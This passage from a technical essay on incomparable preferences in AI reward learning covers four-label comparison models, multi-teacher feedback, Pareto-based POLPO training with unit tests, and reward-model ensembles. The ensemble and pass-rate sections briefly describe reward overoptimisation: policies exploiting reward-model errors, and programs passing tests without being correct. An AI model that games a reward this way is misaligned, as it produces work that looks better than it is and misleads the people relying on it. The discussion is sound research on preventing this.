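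Judges also needn't pick at random when a choice is hard. Wang points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by thinking it over. A judge who settles every hard case in favour of caution would choose B over both A and A+ every time, just as someone who firmly ranks B first would.

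Benavoli and colleagues work out what happens when the picking does vary. Their judge has two utilities in mind. Each time she has to choose between incomparable options, she combines the utilities with a new random weight, which has mean $t$ and a standard deviation of about $\tau$. If the first option's advantages on the two utilities are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, she chooses it with a probability of approximately

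$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$. A+ has the same average advantage, 0.25, over A and over B. Yet the judge chooses A+ over A practically every time, and over B only 59% of the time, because the denominator is 21 times larger when the opponent is B. She has made no mistake, but a learner that assumes a single utility plus random error will treat her as unreliable exactly where her values conflict. Benavoli and colleagues use this result in a wider analysis of when a machine should let people switch it off.

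The uneven noise can also help distinguish indecision from indifference. In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how to do this from choice behaviour, using all the options a person would be willing to take from each menu rather than a single pick. Suppose she would take either option from a menu of A and B, only A+ from a menu of A and A+, and either option from a menu of B and A+. If she were indifferent between A and B, they would be interchangeable in other menus too. Since she rejects A but not B when A+ is available, she is undecided between A and B. Drago and colleagues, who take their four possible answers from Eliaz and Ok, note that Ok and Gerelt Tserenjigmid later did the same with choice frequencies. Both methods need several menus that share options, including one with an option like A+. Without such an option, an undecided person's choices look the same as an indifferent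 person's.

### People who decline to choose

A simpler remedy is to let people decline. *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reports several studies in which enlarging or improving the set of options could make people more likely to put off the decision, look for alternatives or take the default. This wouldn't happen if people gave every option a value and took the highest, because the best option would be at least as good as before and waiting would be no more attractive. Tversky and Shafir attribute the effect to conflict, and found that people declined more often when neither option dominated than when one was clearly better.

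Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, discusses the standard assumption that consumers reduce each product's attributes to a single utility before choosing. Uncertainty about which product they prefer then plays no role. On the psychological account, people sometimes decline to choose precisely to avoid making the trade-off between attributes.

People also decline to choose for reasons other than incomparability. Dhar mentions that they may find none of the options attractive, or think it worthwhile to keep looking. Drago and colleagues cite Dhar for the finding that people defer more when the options are similarly attractive, which sounds more like near-indifference than conflict. So a developer can't relabel every refusal as "incomparable".

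Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran two experiments with real goods in which one group had to choose and the other could defer at a small cost. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than the first group's. This supports letting judges answer "incomparable", but it is little evidence that judges who give that answer find the options incomparable. People who decline whenever they are unsure of their own taste would also make more consistent choices when they do choose.

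In these experiments, a model of dominant choice explained the second group's behaviour, including its deferrals, better than standard rational choice did. The model allows preferences to be incomplete and assumes that a person takes an option only if she ranks it at least as high as every other.

### Four labels and four scores

Drago and colleagues build the fourth answer, "incomparable", into reward learning. A judge sees two trajectories, which are records of what a system did, and labels the pair with one of the four answers. Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as a report that objectives conflict. They recognise that a judge may also fail to compare two trajectories because the request is ambiguous or information is missing, but they set those cases aside in their model.

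The judge's utility is a hidden vector with $d$ components. The developer knows $d$ but not the components, and finding the smallest sufficient $d$ would mean solving the order-dimension problem described earlier. Let $\delta$ be the first trajectory's utility vector minus the second's. The model has to meet three requirements:

- If the first trajectory is far better on every objective, "first is better" is the most probable label, and likewise for the second.
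- If the two are equal on every objective, "equally good" is the most probable label.
- If the first is far better on some objectives and worse by the same amount on the others, "incomparable" is the most probable label.

The proposed model is a multi-objective version of Bradley-Terry. It gives each label a score:

$$h_{\succ} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\prec} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\approx} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\parallel} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta.$$

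The probability of a label is its $e^h$ divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four labels. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the judge generally answers "equally good" and "incomparable", and $\gamma$ sets the sensitivity to conflict. The standard deviation measures how much the advantages vary across objectives. With two objectives, $h_{\parallel}$ is $\gamma|\delta_1 - \delta_2|/\sqrt{2} + \beta$. With one objective and no "incomparable" label, the model reduces to Davidson's model of ties.

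With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the difference between A+ and B is (5.5, −5), so the two preference scores are 0.25 and −0.25. The tie score is 0.5, and the incomparability score is 0.5 × 10.5/√2, or about 3.71. The exponentials of these scores are 1.28, 0.78, 1.65 and 40.9, so the probability of "incomparable" is 40.9/44.7, or about 0.92. The table adds three other pairs, including the earlier D = (8, 1) and E = (7.9, 9).

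| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3% | 3% | 4% | 90% |
| A+ and B | 3% | 2% | 4% | 92% |
| A+ and A | 26% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| E and D | 73% | 0% | 2% | 25% |

Improving A to A+ leaves it unranked against B, as the small-improvement test requires. But the most probable label for A+ against A is "equally good", even though A+ is plainly better. This is mostly because the utilities are small. If they were all ten times larger, the judge would prefer A+ to A 62% of the time, although she would still call them incomparable 30% of the time. A developer should therefore build the ranking from the learned utilities or the scores, not from the most probable label for each pair.

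### The weights behind the labels

The scores contain a more familiar structure. With two objectives and $\beta = 0$, "first is better" outscores "incomparable" when

$$\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} > \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}}\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2|.$$

This is true exactly when the first option has the higher weighted sum at every weight from $\tfrac12 - \gamma/\sqrt2$ to $\tfrac12 + \gamma/\sqrt2$. So, apart from ties and noise, the judge applies a unanimity rule to a range of admissible weights. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the range is about 0.15 to 0.85, which is why E usually beats D even though E is slightly less useful. A $\gamma$ of about 0.14 gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and as $\gamma$ approaches 0.71 the rule approaches Pareto dominance.

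With more objectives, the admissible weights fill a ball of radius $2\gamma/d$ around equal weights. For three objectives, the differences that count as improvements form a circular cone. A utility vector and three parameters can therefore describe a ranking that a finite set of weighted sums can only approximate.

Adding objectives also creates a problem for the ball. Suppose there are four, and one option is much better on three but worse by the same amount on the fourth. The third requirement is that this pair be labeled "incomparable", which requires $\gamma$ above 0.577. If an option is instead better on one objective and equal on the other three, it dominates, so "better" should outscore "incomparable", but that requires $\gamma$ below 0.577. Drago and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ can meet both conditions only with two or three objectives. They trace the problem to the standard deviation,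 which increases as the advantages differ more in size, even when none is negative.

A judge could reasonably prefer an answer that is much better on three criteria and worse on one, so requiring "incomparable" in such cases is questionable. The requirement builds Pareto dominance into the model, and Pareto dominance tends to leave easy choices unranked.

### Why the labels make training harder

Training minimises the average of $-\log$ of the probability of the label the judge gave. For ordinary Bradley-Terry with a reward that is linear in known features, this loss is convex, so a training run that can't improve by small steps has found the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting the three requirements can have a loss that is convex in $\delta$ for all four labels, if there are at least two objectives. With two objectives, the proof looks at differences of the form $(x,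 -x)$, with $x$ running from very negative to very positive:

1. At both extremes, "incomparable" is the most probable of four labels, so its probability is above ¼ and its loss is finite. A convex curve that approaches a finite value in both directions must be flat. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability $p$ for every $x$.
2. At $x = 0$, "equally good" is more probable than $p$, so $p$ is below ½. At the extremes, "equally good" is less probable than $p$. If its probability approached a positive value at either extreme, convexity would prevent it from falling on the way there. So it has to approach zero at both.
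3. At each extreme, the two preference labels share the remaining $1 - p$. Each is less probable than $p$, so each keeps a probability above $1 - 2p$, which is positive. By the argument in step 1, their probabilities are also constant.
4. With the other three probabilities constant, "equally good" has a constant probability too, and it must be zero. But it was supposed to be the most probable label at $x = 0$.

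A judge who answers "incomparable" indicates that two trajectories conflict, but not which one is better on which objective. Two opposite explanations fit this label equally well, but the midpoint between them has no conflict, so the loss for the label is not convex. In the model of Drago and colleagues, the loss remains convex for the other three labels.

The practical cost appears in a bound on the error. Suppose the utilities are linear in $k$ features and training on $N$ comparisons stops at a local optimum. With probability at least $1 - q$, the KL divergence between the judge's label probabilities and the learned ones is at most of the order of

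$$\gamma^* R\Lambda d^{3/2}k\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/q)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^* R\Lambda\sqrt{dk}\;P(\parallel),$$

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. $R$ and $\Lambda$ limit the size of the parameters and of the feature differences, $\gamma^*$ is the judge's true sensitivity to conflict, and $P(\parallel)$ is the probability that the judge answers "incomparable". Four times as many comparisons halve the part that contains $N$, but do nothing to the part that contains $P(\parallel)$. The guarantee is therefore weakest for judges who use the new label most.

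This is an upper limit, so a particular training run may do much better. The part with $P(\parallel)$ also disappears if training finds the global optimum. With two objectives, this is possible at least in principle, because the problem becomes convex once the learner assumes which objective favours which trajectory in every incomparable pair. For a fixed number of features, the number of combinations of these assumptions worth checking grows only polynomially with $N$. Drago and colleagues leave three or more objectives as an open problem. Neural reward models have non-convex losses even with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, so this theorem matters less to their developers than to users of linear models.

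### What the labels identify

The label probabilities, even if known exactly, do not fully determine the utilities. The four scores depend on $\delta$ only through its sum and its standard deviation. Given sufficiently varied comparisons, the learner can recover the sum of the objectives. But the standard deviation always appears multiplied by $\gamma$, so halving every standard deviation and doubling $\gamma$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The developer therefore has to assume a value for $\gamma$.

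That assumption affects which options the learned vectors leave unranked. Suppose the judge's true $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the developer fixes it at 0.5. The learned conflicts are then half their true size:

| Pair | True difference | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (5, −5) | (2.5, −2.5) |
| A+ and A | (0.5, 0) | (0.375, 0.125) |
| E and D | (−0.1, 8) | (1.925, 5.975) |

A and B remain unranked, but E now dominates D. In general, one learned vector Pareto-dominates another when all true weights from 0.25 to 0.75 give the same ranking, and a larger guess would narrow that range further. A guess below the true value can leave real improvements unranked. At 0.125, the difference between A+ and A becomes (0.75, −0.25), so an improvement becomes a conflict. Drago and colleagues assume that the developer's value is at least the true one, which keeps all the real improvements but may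 rank pairs that Pareto dominance among the true vectors leaves unranked. More labels can't correct a guess that is too high or too low.

With three or more objectives, the model also cannot recover the individual objectives. The differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the model gives them identical label probabilities, even though the first is a clear improvement and the second is a conflict between objectives. The learner can rotate all the utilities around the line where every objective is equal in infinitely many ways without changing the fit, whereas with two objectives it can only swap them.

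The ranking defined by the scores avoids both problems because it depends on the sum and on $\gamma$ times the standard deviation, both of which the labels determine. A developer who wants to know which pairs the judge finds incomparable can compare $h_{\succ}$ and $h_{\prec}$ with $h_{\parallel}$, correcting for $\beta$, and ignore the separate components. The developer can't interpret those components individually, for example by calling the third one "honesty".

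Drago and colleagues instead pass the learned vectors to a multi-objective algorithm and examine which guarantees still hold. The best policy for equal weights is always correct. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is Pareto-optimal for the true ones, though an overestimated $\gamma$ can leave out the more extreme trade-offs. With three objectives, this holds only for weights close to equal. For other weights, even with the correct $\gamma$, the guarantee allows another policy to be better on all three objectives by up to a quarter of the largest objective's range. With more than three objectives, the guarantees are vacuous, and Drago and colleagues conjecture that four labels can't identify an arbitrary number of dimensions under any model.

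They illustrate the difference on a 5 × 5 grid. A simulated judge who follows their model labels 5,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories, and the learner estimates a reward for each cell, using the judge's true $\gamma$. When the objectives are reaching the bottom-right corner and staying in the top row, the learner recovers the corner reward almost exactly, and the top-row reward up to a constant. When avoiding obstacles is added as a third objective, part of the obstacle penalty appears in the other two rewards, and the top-row reward becomes positive at the corner target. These results, averaged over ten runs, confirm the identifiability theorem in a small case, but they can't show how well the labels would work with people, because the simulated judge fits the model perfectly.

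### Separate feedback for each objective

The components are easier to recover if the developer asks about them one at a time. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, collect ordinary binary choices from several teachers, each of whom cares about something different, and train one reward model per teacher. The procedure alternates between learning rewards and learning behaviour:

1. The system explores without any task reward, to produce varied clips of behaviour.
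2. Each teacher compares pairs of clips, and the system updates that teacher's reward model on that teacher's answers alone.
3. The system recalculates the rewards of its stored experience with the updated models.
4. It trains a set of policies, each on a different weighting of the teachers' rewards, and returns to step 2.

In the main version, the questions also specify the trade-off weights a teacher should apply, which vary but stay close to the teacher's own. Adikari and colleagues report that the method still finds good compromises with standard reward models that don't use these weights.

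LEMUR was tested on four simulated tasks with scripted teachers. In one, a running robot has a teacher who rewards speed and another who rewards slow, energy-efficient movement. Pooling all the answers into one reward model, or averaging the two learned rewards, led to almost no progress. Some of LEMUR's advantage over these two baselines comes from the scoring, which uses the best policy in the set for each teacher, while each baseline produces only one policy. A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, which also trains six policies but learns one vector reward model from pooled answers. On a hopping robot, LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million against PbMORL's 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the two were within a standard deviation of each other.

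The learned rewards also varied in accuracy, with a rank correlation to a teacher's true rewards of 0.95 for the hopping robot, 0.71 for the running robot and 0.52 for a robot arm closing a drawer. Performance held up reasonably well when up to 15% of the labels were wrong. In a small human trial, two of the researchers acted as teachers for the running robot, one favouring speed and the other calm movement. Each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes, and at least one of the resulting policies balanced the two styles.

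Nobody in this procedure needs to understand incomparability, and the developer knows what each reward means because they know who supplied the answers. But the answers don't show how the objectives compare. Suppose one teacher judges usefulness and another judges caution, and the developer learns that D is slightly more useful and E is far more cautious. Neither teacher has said whether that makes E better overall. The resulting partial order is Pareto dominance, which leaves such pairs unranked even when the choice is easy. If the teachers are different people with different aims, an unranked pair may also reflect a disagreement between them rather than a choice that either finds hard.

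The two kinds of feedback would work well together. Separate questions could fix the dimensions, and four-label questions about whole trajectories could then show how wide a range of weights the judge accepts. That would remove the rotations and give the conflicts a scale, so the developer would no longer have to guess $\gamma$.

### Whether ordinary raters can use the label

All of this assumes that judges answer "incomparable" only when they find the options incomparable. Wang doubts that most people could do this reliably, because the concept is uncommon and distinguishing it from indifference and uncertainty takes careful thought. Training a small group of experts would solve that problem, but Wang objects that their judgements wouldn't represent the population and would lack democratic legitimacy.

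The four-label model is vulnerable to this kind of misuse. If raters choose "incomparable" at a constant rate because they are cautious or tired, $\beta$ can account for much of the effect. But if they choose it mainly for technical medical answers they don't understand, the learner will infer that usefulness and caution conflict in those answers. Adding more raters who don't understand the answers either will increase its confidence in that conclusion.

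Wang's objection is strongest against a button labelled only "incomparable". Raters can supply the same information without the concept. Participants in the deferral experiments didn't need a theory of value to decline a choice, and the small-improvement test requires only ordinary comparisons. A developer could offer "A", "B" and "can't choose", and follow each "can't choose" with a version of A that contains one more useful detail. If the rater prefers the new version to A and now picks it over B, the original pair was close to a tie. If she prefers it to A but still can't choose between it and B, indifference is unlikely. The developer can then explain the medical background and ask again, to check whether she lacked that knowledge.

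This takes three or four questions instead of the one needed for a forced choice, and the added detail has to be large enough for the rater to notice. A developer could ask the follow-ups for only a sample of the pairs that raters decline to compare, and use the results to estimate how many of the remaining refusals reflect a conflict of values.

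## Training a language model directly on a partial order

For some tasks, software can compare answers without human judges. Programming problems come with unit tests, and a script can check whether a reply stays under 100 words or avoids commas. Each response has a list of passes and failures, and Pareto dominance ranks some pairs of responses but not others. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which trains language models on this partial order without first turning it into a reward.

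### Adding up the allowed rankings

Suppose a model writes three programs for a problem with three tests, where 1 means a pass:

- $y_1$ = (1, 1, 0)
- $y_2$ = (0, 0, 1)
- $y_3$ = (1, 0, 0)

The first program dominates the third because it passes the same test and one more. The second passes the only test that both of the others fail, so it is incomparable with both. The three programs are ordered like A+, B and A in the medical example.

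POLPO scores each response with DPO's implicit reward, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as a log-ratio of probabilities:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ sets the scale of the scores, which all start at zero.

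The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings, turns the scores into probabilities. It fills a ranking from the top, choosing each time among the remaining responses with probability proportional to $w = e^{s}$. Three of the six possible rankings put $y_1$ above $y_3$: 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. With $W = w_1 + w_2 + w_3$, their total probability is

$$\frac{w_1}{W}\cdot\frac{w_2}{w_2+w_3} + \frac{w_1}{W}\cdot\frac{w_3}{w_2+w_3} + \frac{w_2}{W}\cdot\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_3} = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_3}.$$

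The score of $y_2$ cancels. Training minimises $-\log$ of this total, which pushes $s_1$ up and $s_3$ down but does not directly affect $s_2$.

The same method works for larger groups, although the result is usually less simple. If one program is correct and two are wrong, the correct one must come first, and the probability of this is 1/3 when the scores are equal. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities would give 1/4, because it treats the comparisons as independent. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, but the algorithm only has to go through the sets of responses that could remain at each step, and there are at most 256 of these. In the coding experiments, this computation added less than 0.1% to the training time.

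Statisticians used this likelihood before POLPO but interpreted it differently. In *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019) assume that everyone has a complete ranking and that the data contain only part of it. Two items are then left unranked because their order was not observed, whereas in POLPO they are left unranked because test results conflict. The formula is the same, so the loss treats both cases the same way.

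### What other training signals do with the same programs

An all-pass reward gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. All three programs get 0, so there is nothing to learn from the group.

A pass-rate reward gives programs $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ scores of 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. GRPO, a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then discourages $y_2$ as strongly as $y_3$, although $y_2$ is the only program that passes the third test.

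Treating the unranked pairs as ties causes a different problem, because it works against the one comparison that the tests support. Ties are most probable at equal scores, so marking $y_2$ as tied with both other programs pulls all three scores together. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* likewise found that training on ties kept models closer to the reference model.

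GraphDPO, the method in *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is closer to POLPO. It learns from a graph of comparisons in which incomparable programs with the same pass rate share a layer and are not compared. But every program in a higher layer still ranks above every program in a lower one, so $y_1$ ranks above $y_2$. No arrangement of layers can represent the example, because $y_2$ would have to share a layer with both $y_1$ and $y_3$. GraphDPO's loss also works on graphs without layers, and Yamashita and colleagues use it on the Pareto comparisons as a baseline.

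*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that pass rates measure progress poorly. It compared them with all-pass rewards on three language models, and found that pass rates gave more feedback but no reliable improvement. Qwen3-4B solved 44.2% of test problems on the first attempt when trained on pass rates, and 46.4% when trained on all-pass rewards. Li and colleagues found that a brute-force program can pass many tests while a nearly correct one fails them, and that updates from partly correct programs tend to cancel out.

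Pareto dominance only partly solves this. If a small bug makes a nearly correct program fail every test, any program that passes at least one test dominates it.

### The FizzBuzz experiment

Yamashita and colleagues first tried POLPO on a version of FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise. The program should return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both and the number itself otherwise. Each program has three branches, each with a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words. The first branch whose divisor divides the input determines the output. Each number from 1 to 60 is a separate test. The policy is a table of probabilities for each branch, not a language model, so the experimenters could calculate exactly how likely it was to write a correct program.

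Only two of about 5.5 million possible programs are correct, and both check for multiples of 15 first. Consider two flawed programs, each with a last branch that never applies:

- P returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, then "Buzz" for multiples of 5. It passes 56 tests and fails on 15, 30, 45 and 60.
- Q returns "FizzBuzz" for multiples of 15, then "Fizz" for multiples of 3. It passes 52 tests and fails on the eight multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3.

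Changing Q's last branch is enough to complete it, but changing P's last branch wouldn't help, because the check for 15 has to come first. A pass-rate reward still scores P higher. The two programs are incomparable under Pareto dominance, so training on that order doesn't favour P, which is harder to fix.

Yamashita and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and up to 512,000 programs, and repeated the experiment with 7 and 11 in place of 5. POLPO reached a 0.9 probability of writing a correct program in every run, after an average of roughly 96,000 to 100,000 programs, depending on the divisors. GRPO with an all-pass reward never reached 0.9, which is unsurprising because a policy that picks branches at random has only about a 17% chance of writing even one correct program in 512,000 attempts. GRPO with a pass-rate reward reached 0.9 in three of five runs with 5, three of five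 with 7, and one of five with 11.

Another version kept POLPO's likelihood but ranked programs by pass rate. On the original task, it succeeded in one of five runs when the largest allowed divisor was 15, three of five when it was 30, and all five when it was 60. POLPO succeeded in all fifteen runs. Pareto comparisons therefore made learning more reliable, though the pass-rate version, oddly, did best in the largest search space.

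### Results on code and instructions

The language-model experiments use more realistic tasks. MBPP contains short Python problems with three tests each, and APPS contains competition-style problems with varying numbers of tests. IFM5 and MulDimIF contain requests with several checkable constraints. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which the response passed every check. APPS results come from one seed, and the others are averages over three seeds.

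| Method | MBPP, 0.6B model | MBPP, 4B model | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
| GRPO, all-pass | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 88.3 |
| GRPO, pass rate | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 | 89.1 |
| DPO on Pareto pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 | 89.0 |
| GraphDPO on Pareto pairs | 41.3 | 65.9 | 21.8 | 59.6 | 89.7 |
| POLPO, ranked by pass rate | 42.0 | 67.4 | – | – | – |
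| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 | 90.1 |

POLPO has the highest average in every column, but several leads are small. On APPS, REINFORCE++, another all-pass method, scored 24.3. On IFM5, ordinary DPO on the Pareto pairs did almost as well as POLPO, so most of POLPO's gain over GRPO there doesn't require the likelihood of the whole partial order. On MBPP, the same DPO baseline did worse than GRPO.

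Yamashita and colleagues also trained a model on AceCode, a larger set of programming problems, with one seed. On HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, POLPO and all-pass GRPO both scored 78.0% on the original tests. On an extended set of tests, POLPO scored 72.6% and all-pass GRPO 70.7%, a difference of three problems out of 164.

The comparison between POLPO and its pass-rate version on MBPP is the most relevant test of whether respecting incomparability helps. The two versions differ only when a group contains programs that pass conflicting sets of tests, neither of which contains the other. Groups with both a dominance pair and a conflict made up at most about 7% of groups for the 0.6B model and 2% for the 4B model. The smaller model's 2.7-point gain thus depends on few groups, and the pass-rate version's results had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across seeds. The larger model's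 0.5-point gain is well within the variation. Such groups were more common on APPS and AceCode, at about 14–23%, but the experiments there didn't include the pass-rate version. FizzBuzz provides clearer evidence that respecting incomparability helps, but it is a toy problem.

### An unranked target and a ranked policy

The partial order that POLPO uses as its training target passes the small-improvement test, since $y_1$ ranks above $y_3$ and $y_2$ is unranked against both. It also distinguishes incomparability from indifference, because if $y_2$ had the same results as $y_3$, $y_1$ would rank above both. Sampling more programs doesn't change these results, and adding a fourth test can't rank $y_1$ against $y_2$, because each still passes a test that the other fails.

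The trained policy, however, gives every response a score, and scores are always ordered. If the three scores could move independently, a POLPO update starting from the reference model would raise $s_1$ above zero, lower $s_3$ by the same amount and leave $s_2$ at zero. That would put B midway between A and A+, as Bradley-Terry training did in the first section. In a real network the responses share parameters, so, as Yamashita and colleagues point out, the probability of $y_2$ can change even though the loss doesn't directly push its score up or down.

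This order may not mean much. Yamashita and colleagues show that the policy is the best one for its own scores, given a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but the same algebra applies to any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses, even one never trained on comparisons. The order can also be a poor guide to what people prefer. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, the log-ratio of one DPO-trained model picked the preferred response in about 55% of pairs, compared with 70% for a strong explicit reward model and 50% for guessing.

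The policy also orders responses by how likely it is to produce each one. Suppose training doubles one response's probability from 1% to 2% and leaves another's at 10%. The first has the higher log-ratio, but the model still produces the second five times as often. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider the order by probability more important in practice, because users receive samples from the policy. They found that for most leading preference-tuned models, this order agreed with human preferences on fewer than 60% of pairs.

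Even so, the policy's sampling probabilities give a complete ranking of the responses to a given prompt. The log-odds between responses sum to zero around every cycle, a condition that the coin-flipping judge's choices in the first section failed. So no policy's sampling probabilities for a single prompt can reproduce those choices.

This argument doesn't cover a model that chooses between two options listed in its prompt, because each pair of options is then a different prompt. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models such choices and found patterns that no single ranking with independent random errors could explain. In moral dilemmas, for example, one model chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman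 rather than the athlete. A mixture of several complete rankings often predicted the choices better. This is weak evidence of incomparability, because explaining some models' answers about which isotope has the longer half-life, a question with a correct answer, also required several rankings.

### Conflicts on the way to a shared goal

The goal of training with POLPO is a program with results (1, 1, 1), which dominates both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Those two responses are incomparable kinds of partial progress, and such incomparability tends to disappear as training succeeds. On MulDimIF, 31% of response groups contained both a dominance pair and a conflict before training. Afterwards 0.5% did, and most groups consisted entirely of responses that passed every check.

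Policies that are incomparable on separate measures can also be ranked if the goal is to do well on both at once. MathIF combines mathematics problems with instructions about the form of the answer. When Qwen3-0.6B answered without a separate reasoning stage, the policy trained with all-pass GRPO solved 31.4% of the problems and followed all the instructions 55.7% of the time. The policy trained with POLPO solved 26.9% and followed all the instructions 81.4% of the time, so neither policy dominates the other. Yamashita and colleagues can still rank POLPO higher because their goal is to do both on the same problem, and POLPO did so on 21.4% of the problems, compared with 20.2% for GRPO.

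There is no such goal for the medical answers if no available answer is both as useful as A+ and as cautious as B. Comparisons based on Pareto dominance could teach a model to prefer A+ to A. But if a group contains only A+ and B, every ranking is allowed, so the total probability is 1 and the loss is zero. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with POLPO learns nothing from groups in which no answer dominates another. It is reasonable for training to stop there when values really conflict, but the model will still produce one answer more often than the other. Unless other training examples change its preference between A+ and B, that preference will be the one it had before POLPO began.

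## Reward-model ensembles as sets of admissible utilities

Each number in a vector reward measures a different value, such as usefulness or caution. An ensemble of reward models also gives every answer several numbers, but each model rates the whole answer. Five reward models therefore define five complete rankings, or formally, a set of five utility functions. Whether that set represents an incomplete ranking depends on why the models differ. In most ensembles they differ by accident, and developers merge their scores into one.

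### Building and combining an ensemble

Developers use ensembles mainly against overoptimisation. A language model trained on a learned reward tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates, so eventually the learned score keeps rising while real quality falls. If several reward models make different mistakes, few answers will score too highly on all of them.

Developers can get different models with the least compute by repeating the last stage of training with a new random seed, which changes the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. Changing the pretraining seed takes far more compute. Developers can also train each member on a different part of the data, or on labels from a different group of annotators.

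Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of an answer:

- **Mean:** $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$
- **Worst case:** $\min_i r_i$
- **Mean minus a disagreement penalty:** $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_k)$

The experimenters trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds, and used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. When the ensembles picked the best of up to 12,500 drafts, all three rules for combining the models' scores improved the final quality by up to about 30% over a single model. The gain rose to about 75% when the experimenters flipped a quarter of the training labels. With flipped labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those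 two rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree. The experiment thus treats disagreement as noise around one correct ranking. This is reasonable for studying overoptimisation, but it assumes that every pair has a ranking.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, for example, their accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked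 the best of 16 new outputs, their picks differed more than half the time.

The more diverse ensembles worked better. With the mean rule, summaries chosen by five models with different pretraining beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. None of the ensembles removed errors common to all their members. After training on helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data, because every reward model overrated lists.

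*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results mathematically. As an ensemble grows, its average converges to the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased, and otherwise to a reward that includes their shared bias. Ensembles also need extra memory and computing, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

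### What the combined scores do to incomparable answers

Suppose an ensemble has two members, one that weights usefulness at 0.4 and one that weights it at 0.6. The table scores the four medical answers, using $\lambda = 0.5$ for the penalty.

| Answer | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.50 | 5.0 | 5.38 |
| A+ | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.75 | 5.2 | 5.60 |
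| B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.50 | 5.0 | 5.38 |
| M | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.40 | 5.4 | 5.40 |

The two members disagree about how A compares with B, and about how A+ compares with B. Under all three rules, A and B tie and A+ beats B, so every rule fails the small-improvement test, as any rule that gives each answer a single score must. The worst-case rule selects M, the compromise that Levi's E-admissibility rule excluded, while the other two select A+.

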